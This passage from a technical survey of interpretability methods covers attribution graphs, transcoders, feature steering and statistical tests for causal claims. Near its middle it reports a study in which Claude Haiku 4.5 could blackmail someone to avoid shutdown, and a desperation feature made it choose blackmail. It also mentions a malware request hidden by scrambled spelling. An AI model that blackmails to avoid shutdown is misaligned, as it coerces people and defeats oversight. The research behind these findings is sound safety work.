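where u′ is the value of u on the other prompt. The method calculates ∂d/∂u with every node between u and d held constant, which excludes effects that reach d through a third feature. For example, if the other prompt raises u by 2, each unit of u directly raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the metric by 0.3, then the edge weight is 0.3. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

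To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit C accounts for, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. On tasks that require a verb to agree with its subject, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half.

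This comparison favours the feature circuits, because each error node contains a whole vector while a neuron is a single number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced performance. The evaluation also excluded the first third of each circuit, where features tend to respond to specific words that differed between the training and test prompts.

Marks and colleagues annotated smaller circuits for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural and directly promoted the matching verb form. Others detected the boundaries of the clause "that the teacher sees" and helped carry information about "girls" to the end of it. The circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B. To keep them small enough to annotate, the researchers chose thresholds that gave a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning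 the circuits accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance.

A circuit can also show that a behaviour has several causes when it seems to have only one. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted text into clusters of similar predictions and built a circuit for each. The circuit for a cluster of numbered sequences combined general features for counting upwards with narrow ones that recognised repeated patterns, such as the word "Chapter" before each number.

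### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to correct a biased classifier. They trained the classifier to predict a person's profession from a biography, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted profession perfectly in the training data, and the classifier learned to rely on it.

Their correction method, SHIFT, starts by building a circuit for the classifier's predictions. A person then examines each feature, decides whether it is relevant to the task, and ablates the irrelevant ones. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still ablated. The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant for a classifier based on Pythia-70M, and 43 of 46 for one based on Gemma 2 2B. One of the irrelevant features fired on female-related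 words and promoted "husband" and "née".

The classifiers' test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the predictions match the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier no longer relies on gender.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
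| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Profession accuracy for the worst of the four groups rose from 24.4% to 89.0% with Pythia and from 18.2% to 92.9% with Gemma. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect. The researchers abandoned a version that used neurons because they couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to judge them.

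SHIFT is useful because it needs no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. However, the researchers had introduced the bias themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably a person would notice an unexpected one. They also judged the features by their top passages and promoted tokens, without using the edges. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method selects relevant features, but it barely tests whether the method connects them correctly.

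### Replacing the MLPs

In a sparse feature circuit, the path between two features often runs through an MLP. MLPs are nonlinear, so the edge weight is only an approximation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) develops a similar approach for larger models.

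They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k contains the activations of the features at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} determines what they contribute to layer ℓ. An ordinary transcoder covers only one layer, so a graph can contain a long chain of nearly identical features that pass the same information along. On one prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph simpler, but it can also hide steps that the original model really takes.

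Substituting the transcoder's reconstructions for the MLP outputs gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. Even with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only about 50% of test cases. The test used tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases.

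Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back as error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors that rescale activations between layers. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

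Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another's input linear. The edge weight from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. If a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. Such contributions add up to the feature's whole input, apart from any fixed offset, and the feature fires if the total exceeds its threshold.

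The graph also contains nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the most likely outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain what produced them. An investigator therefore can't trace a path back past an error node.

Training the transcoder is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. Investigators can reuse a trained transcoder for any prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building the graphs on open-weight models. Arora and colleagues' neuron-based method needs no transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues expect neuron graphs to be useful too, although their transcoder features scored substantially better than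 neurons on interpretability.

### Pruning by total influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output through every path. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of all edges entering the same node, so that the incoming shares add up to 1. If matrix A contains these shares, then A² gives the influence through paths with two edges, A³ through paths with three, and so on. The total is

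B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The table uses invented shares for the Dallas prompt and leaves out the input tokens. Each middle column shows where one node gets its input.

| Source | "Austin" output | "Say Austin" feature | "Texas" feature | "Say a capital" feature | Total influence on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 |
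| "Texas" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Say Austin" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Say a capital" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Capital" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Four error nodes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.225 |

The Texas feature has a direct share of 0.2 and a further 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through "say Austin", for a total of 0.5. Dallas contributes only 0.1 directly, but it supplies 90% of the input to Texas, so its total influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, the highest in the graph.

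Pruning sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, by default 80%. In the example, the influences add up to 2.25, and the top four features account for 1.8 of that, exactly 80%. The "capital" feature drops out even though it provides most of the input to "say a capital", so a pruned graph can lose the start of a path. A similar step then prunes the edges. It multiplies each edge's share by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that account for about 98% of the total.

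These settings typically cut the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, and they show the trade-off on a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from tokens and features still in the graph.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
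|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The influence scores use absolute values, so the investigator has to check the signs of the original edges to see which features suppress the answer.

### The Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. They pruned the graph, then grouped features with similar roles into supernodes. Dallas features activated Texas features, which promoted "say Austin" features. Features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which also promoted "say Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which suggested that the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

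The researchers then tested these connections in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their usual values. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

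The change to "Sacramento" is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because it shows that changing the state changes the capital the model gives. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because, depending on the layers involved, the intervention can guarantee that a feature's direct effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give more weight to changes in the model's answer.

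Other prompts of this kind give similar graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features, and the groups included one for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more broadly by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In a separate test, they made the same changes to the original and local replacement models. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged further over subsequent layers. Long paths through a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

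Researchers at several organisations have since reproduced and extended the method in a joint project, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied it to how GPT-2 compares numbers, which researchers had already studied. The method recovered interesting structure, but the results suggest that transcoders may divide up a computation differently from the original model.

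### When an intervention changes which features fire

An attribution graph describes the features that were active before an intervention, but the intervention can activate others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies how often this happens with TopK dictionaries, which keep only the k features with the highest candidate values.

Suppose k = 2 and the candidate values at the next layer are 4.1, 2.2 and 1.7, so the first two features are active. An intervention lowers the second value to 1.8 and raises the third to 1.9. The second feature drops from 2.2 to zero, and the third rises from zero to 1.9. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature will fall from 2.2 to 1.8.

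Li measured this in five pairs of public dictionaries for adjacent layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next dictionary selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in feature activations. Weaker interventions changed the selection less often. Reducing a feature to 90% of its original value did so in 19 to 25% of cases.

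Li's solution, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's candidate value and then selects the top k again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. With a ReLU dictionary, in which features rise gradually from zero, the standard graph's median error was only 0.075, so most of the problem comes from TopK's sudden jumps. Features also jump from zero at a threshold in the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use, but Li measured only TopK and ReLU dictionaries.

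Better predictions of the features didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted feature activations back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced an intervention's effect on subject–verb agreement. The average error was 0.146 logits for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

The error term explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the reconstructed activation changes abruptly, while the model's real activation may barely change. The error term normally changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess change, but Li's test kept the old error term, so the excess remained. Investigators should select features again to find out which ones an intervention will switch on, but this result gives no reason to use the new selection to predict the model's answer.

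Rerunning the next layer is simpler for a small number of interventions. On an A100 GPU, calculating the exact effects of 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. The margin graph also lost its advantage over the standard graph on the Pythia-70M pair when Li ablated 16 features together. Its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the standard graph.

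### Using connections to tell similar features apart

Connections can also show what a feature does when its label is ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two middle-layer features that fired on the same token in the prompt, had similar top passages and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change it.

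The difference was clear from the later features each one connected to. The feature that changed the answer led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led mainly to features for hexadecimal codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

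To list a feature's connections across many prompts, they used a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced. It starts from the fixed weight V between two features, which depends on how well the direction that feature i writes matches the one that feature j reads. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights but never fire together. The measure therefore adjusts the weight by how strongly the two features fire together:

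connection(i → j) = V(i → j) × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations and E is the average over a large body of text. The connection is zero if the features never fire together. This removes irrelevant pairs, but it can also hide a feature that successfully prevents another from firing. The measure leaves out connections that run through attention, too.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether this information helped Claude Opus 4.7 predict which feature would change an answer. They assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one had an effect on a given prompt. Opus ranked the candidates, and the researchers calculated

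normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding the later features to the usual descriptions lowered the score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). In a group of five, this would move the correct feature from an average position of about 2.8 to 2.4. The improvement is modest, and the test included only 10 groups. Opus ranked each group several times with the candidates in different orders, but this doesn't make up for the small number of groups. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

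The researchers also compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections suggesting that it represented acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model choose blackmail when added. Connections could therefore help investigators decide which features to test when many have similar labels.

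### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including the Dallas one, come from that quarter, and even for these prompts the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

Frozen attention is a major reason for the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model looked there because the word before it was "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

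Ge and colleagues had already found a way to study such choices. An attention score depends on the current token and the token it attends to, so they split the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In one example, GPT-2 copied the "M" in "WebM" because a feature for "Web" at the current token matched a feature at the earlier "M" that recorded "Web" as the previous token. The number of pairs makes this analysis difficult, since 100 active features at each token produce 10,000 pairs for every two tokens in a single attention head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later added explanations of this kind to attribution graphs.

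The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and these are active by default. Features for familiar people suppress them, so an explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include a feature that is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including any feature that was active on either prompt.

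Sometimes error nodes hide most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. This is a serious weakness for safety research.

Each graph describes one prompt, and small changes in wording can bring in different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Other results suggest that some features still recur across graphs for related prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features behind probes for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts per concept. The features that best predicted a probe's output appeared in the graphs 6 to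 21 times as often as a random feature, although the rest of each graph varied.

An investigator can look for this core by combining scores from several phrasings. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for factual knowledge. It adds up each feature's scores over token positions, divides by the prompt's median score, and discards features whose activity changes in opposite directions on different prompts. It then combines the scores Φ₁ … Φₘ from m prompts using a power mean:

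combined score = ((1/m) Σₚ Φₚ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to ½ is better for finding features that appear consistently across different wordings, while setting it to 2 favours features with a strong effect on any one wording. For example, a feature that scores 2 on each of two prompts gets a combined score of 2 with either setting, but a feature that scores 0 and 4 gets 1 when ρ is ½ and about 2.8 when ρ is 2.

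## Checking causes by intervening on the model

An investigator can use rankings and graphs to form hypotheses about which features drive a behaviour, then test those hypotheses by changing the features while the model runs and measuring the behaviour again. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this with the "provocative" feature, and Marks and colleagues did it with their biased classifier. The conclusions the experiment supports depend on which features the investigator changes, by how much, and what else they measure.

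### Three causal claims

The statement "these features cause flattery" can mean three different things:

| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the model needs the features to flatter | Ablate them on prompts that normally produce flattery | The model still flatters |
| Sufficiency: the features alone produce flattery | Keep them and set all other features to their averages | The flattery disappears |
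| Specificity: changing the features changes only flattery | Change them and measure other behaviours and abilities | Something else changes too |

Steering is a weaker test of sufficiency than the one in the table. It adds features to a working model, so it shows only that they can trigger the behaviour in combination with the rest of the model. It can also push a feature far beyond its natural range, where the feature may not have its usual effect. Transplanting avoids this second problem by copying the features' activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour to a matched prompt that doesn't.

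Ablation, steering and transplanting all use the same formula. If S is the set of chosen features, the new activation is

x′ = x + Σᵢ∈S (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

Ablation sets fᵢ′ to zero or to the feature's average, transplanting sets it to the feature's value on the other prompt, and steering sets it to a value the investigator chooses. All three leave the other features and the error term unchanged.

### From a shortlist to a causal claim

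A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the shortlist, the behaviour metric and the predicted result before looking at the held-out prompts.
2. Ablate the whole shortlist on held-out prompts that normally produce the behaviour.
3. Transplant the features into matched prompts that don't produce it, then steer with them.
4. Repeat the interventions at several strengths, in both directions.
5. Repeat them with random sets of features from the same layer that fire about as often and as strongly.
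6. Measure fluency and unrelated abilities at every strength.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a similar sequence. Researchers must register a prediction before they generate the test data, and the sequence ends with a check on inputs of a different kind.

The random features have to match the shortlist in how active they are, because almost any active feature would look important compared with inactive ones. If b of R matched random sets have at least as large an effect as the shortlist, the p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + R). For example, if 3 of 199 random sets have an effect at least that large, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02.

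Beating random sets is an easy test to pass. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied three stricter tests to published circuits. The circuits were far from random, but one of the best known passed only two of the tests. The researchers could remove 20% of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect.

Testing a feature at several steering strengths can change its interpretation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature at the highest strength they tested reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of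 those answers were fully coherent. The label described when the feature fired but did not predict the effect of adding it.

### A task with a known answer

For most behaviours, there is no standard for how well a good set of features should perform. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small has to name the recipient in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. Previous research had found that the model relies on three variables: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of them comes first.

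They made one feature by hand for each value of each variable. For an activation a in one of the relevant attention heads, the feature for Mary as recipient is

u(Mary) = (mean of a when the recipient is Mary) − (mean of a over all prompts)

The reconstruction â is the overall mean plus three features, one per variable. Makelov and colleagues calculated the features from 20,000 prompts and checked them on 5,000 others. Their metric m was the logit difference between the recipient and the giver, which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model.

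To test sufficiency, they replaced a with â, which removes the error term, and calculated the share of the original logit difference that remained. To test necessity, they did the reverse and kept only the mean and the error term. The necessity score compares the result with mean ablation, which removes everything specific to the prompt:

necessity = 1 − |m(mean + error) − m(mean)| / |m(original) − m(mean)|

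Suppose mean ablation reduces the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3, and adding back the error term raises it to 0.9. The error term restores 0.6 of the 3.0 lost, or a fifth of the effect, so the score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

The third test was control. To change the recipient from Mary to Alice, they subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Alice). For comparison, they ran a prompt that contained Alice and copied its activation into the original run. The edit succeeded if both interventions led to the same next token. For an SAE, they could remove only one feature and add one. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed feature accounted for, since replacing the whole activation would succeed without separating the variables.

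The hand-made features did well on all three tests. Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on sufficiency and necessity, but much worse than the hand-made features on control. TopK SAEs and another newer design were competitive on control too. Standard SAEs trained on general text did poorly on all three tests. A dictionary can therefore contain the information a behaviour needs without letting an investigator change one part of that information separately.

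In one smaller experiment, GPT-2 Small had to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. Swapping as few as two SAE features gave the same prediction as copying in the real activation in 90% of cases, compared with 38% without an intervention.

The other used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Each prompt described a child who loved one kind of animal and one sport, and the researchers used hand-made features to change the animal. The model then ranked the new animal above the five alternatives 73% of the time, close to the 77.1% they got by copying in the real activation. Its accuracy on the sport, which should not have changed, fell from 85.5% to 82.8%, so the edit was fairly specific. Changing up to eight features from SAEs trained on general stories did not achieve the full effect.

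These tasks use fixed templates with variables that researchers already know. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for flattery, so an investigator can use the same tests but can't check the results against known variables.

### Why testing one feature at a time can mislead

GPT-2 Small has three main attention heads that copy the recipient's name to the output, and eight backup heads that can take over if an ablation disables the main ones. An investigator who ablates one main head may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Makelov and colleagues avoided this mistake by intervening on whole groups of heads with the same role.

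Features can also back each other up, especially when a dictionary has split one concept into several. Suppose features A and B both feed a later step that saturates, so the behaviour metric is 3 × min(1, A + B):

| Intervention | A | B | Metric | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.00 | – |
| Ablate A | 0 | 0.97 | 2.91 | 0.09 |
| Ablate B | 0.95 | 0 | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

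The separate drops add up to 0.24, less than a tenth of the joint effect. Basic attribution gives both features a score of zero, because A + B is well above 1 and a small change in either feature leaves the metric at 3. The features might therefore never reach the shortlist. Integrated gradients, which raises both features from zero together, gives them scores of about 1.48 and 1.52.

The opposite error occurs when a behaviour needs both features. If the metric is 3 × A × B and A and B both equal 1, ablating either one lowers the metric from 3 to 0, so adding the two drops counts the effect twice.

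Testing every pair of features quickly becomes impractical as the shortlist grows, since 100 features make 4,950 pairs. Ablating the whole shortlist first is simpler. If the behaviour stops, the investigator can restore features one at a time or in small groups to see which ones bring it back. Arad and colleagues tested only one feature at a time and list interactions between features as an open problem.

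Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an interaction between three Qwen features that a search for the target behaviour alone would have missed. The features had labels related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. With any one of them subtracted, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre, but with all three subtracted at the same strength, it wrote sentences with placeholders instead of the ingredients and tools.

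The joint intervention also changed the activations more, so the researchers compared it with interventions along random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers after the joint intervention and in 6 of 2,400 after the random ones. The size of the change therefore does not explain the damage. The features contributed to ordinary tasks that their labels gave no reason to test.

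If a behaviour survives ablating every feature on the shortlist, the cause may lie in the error term. For example, if the sparsity penalty has shrunk a component from 1 to 0.8, ablation leaves the remaining 0.2 in the error term. The error term may also contain concepts that have no feature at all. Makelov and colleagues' necessity test can detect both problems, because it measures how much of the behaviour remains with only the average activation and the error term.

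### What strong steering does to the model

Strong steering can change a behaviour simply by damaging the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that every steering method they tested made the model follow instructions less well as the strength increased. In earlier layers, even the target concept became less evident when the steering was too strong.

The loss of ability can be severe. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the three features that ranked highest for reasoning:

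| Feature | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Scores well below that suggest the steered model often failed to give a usable answer, not just that it reasoned less well. An investigator who measured only accuracy might conclude that these features suppress reasoning.

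Standard checks for incoherent text can miss such damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that detectors for loops and abnormal length missed it in some settings where the variety of the model's vocabulary had fallen to a third of its normal level. Scoring the text by its probability under the unsteered model didn't solve this, because repetitive phrases can be quite probable. They added a measure of vocabulary that compares answers to the same prompt. Steering in random directions also reduced variety by a third, so it can serve as a control for damage but not as a harmless baseline.

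Some interventions are more precise. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a case where the model mixed Chinese into an English answer. Suppressing one Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese and preserved the intended answer. This is a single example, but it shows the result to look for in a specificity test.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

A feature can pass all these tests and still be a poor way to control a model. AxBench compared steering methods on 500 concepts taken from SAE labels, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These are the average scores on its scale from 0 to 2:

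| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

The difference-of-means vector, computed from raw activations, needs labelled examples but no dictionary. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in their labelled texts. This raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. They acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' results.

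Later work supports that explanation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags by how well each feature's firing predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best matches that passed a check on the feature's output. On several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved with the new labels. The comparison favours the SAE because it includes only concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature, whereas AxBench set the concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed products.

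Sets of features can also beat simple vectors. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested four ways of selecting features, used their own method to add similar neighbours to each selection, and compared the results with difference-of-means and probe vectors. The table gives the percentage of successful answers. "Conflicts" are cases where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Llama: sentiment | Llama: detoxification | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Gemma: sentiment | Gemma: detoxification |
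|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference of means | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Probe direction | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE features (range) | 68.6–71.3 | 47.3–66.9 | 74.5–85.3 | 59.5–60.1 | 46.4–50.5 | 73.3–75.5 |

All four SAE versions beat the difference of means in five of the six columns. On Llama's sentiment task, they also reduced fluency more, to between 3.95 and 4.26, compared with 4.37 for the difference of means and 4.43 without steering. Liu and colleagues did not include prompting in the comparison.

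AxBench's ranking of SAEs below difference-of-means vectors therefore no longer holds in general, but prompting is still the better choice for making a model express a concept. For a causal claim, the difference-of-means vector is most useful as a baseline. If it changes the behaviour much more than the chosen features do, those features probably miss part of what the model represents at that layer.

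### Statistical guarantees when testing many features

Intervening on many features one by one produces chance findings, just as ranking them by activity does. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 100 features and a 5% error rate, each feature must pass at the 0.05% level. A single test of the whole shortlist on new prompts avoids this problem, but it only supports a claim about the features as a group.

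Checking the results while an experiment runs causes a similar problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks after every batch and stops when the result looks convincing has many chances to mistake random variation for a real effect.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the investigator looks. The method first requires a statement of which prompts and interventions the claim covers. Each test then needs a score between 0 and 1. For a transplant, the score can be the share of the behaviour that it restores:

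recovery = (m(transplant) − m(without behaviour)) / (m(with behaviour) − m(without behaviour))

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. In the simplest version, the interval after n tests is the average score plus or minus

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total permitted error rate, and the δₙ sum to δ over all possible sample sizes. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance. A Bonferroni correction for 100 features widens the 0.070 margin only to 0.077.

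A second version gives narrower intervals when scores vary little. For each possible average μ, it imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against μ. After test scores Y₁ … Yₙ, the gambler has

Kₙ(μ) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − μ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − μ))

where each bet λ depends only on earlier scores. If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the method therefore rules out every μ for which it reaches 20.

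Asiaee tested both versions on circuits of attention heads for indirect object identification. For a 13-head circuit, the betting version needed 102 tests to establish with 95% confidence that average recovery was at least 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,875. A circuit with only three heads passed the same threshold after 110 tests, so high recovery doesn't show that a circuit includes every component that matters.

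The method has not yet had a comparable test on SAE features. It relies on the Bonferroni correction, which is strict when an investigator scans thousands of candidates. Asiaee names control of the false discovery rate as the next step. The limits on the score can also hide harm. If a transplant has a recovery of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, the true average is 0, but the method would count each −1 as 0 and report 0.5.

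The guarantee covers only the prompts and interventions the investigator specified. In a test on a small image classifier, Asiaee measured how often a simplified version of the network agreed with the original after swapping some of its internal values. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

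## Grouping the features behind one behaviour

A set of features that passes every causal test can still be too large to explain one feature at a time. A lightly pruned attribution graph for a short prompt can have several hundred features. Investigators therefore group features that play a similar role into supernodes and treat each supernode as a single unit. The "Texas" and "say Austin" steps in the explanation of the Dallas prompt are supernodes.

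### Grouping by hand

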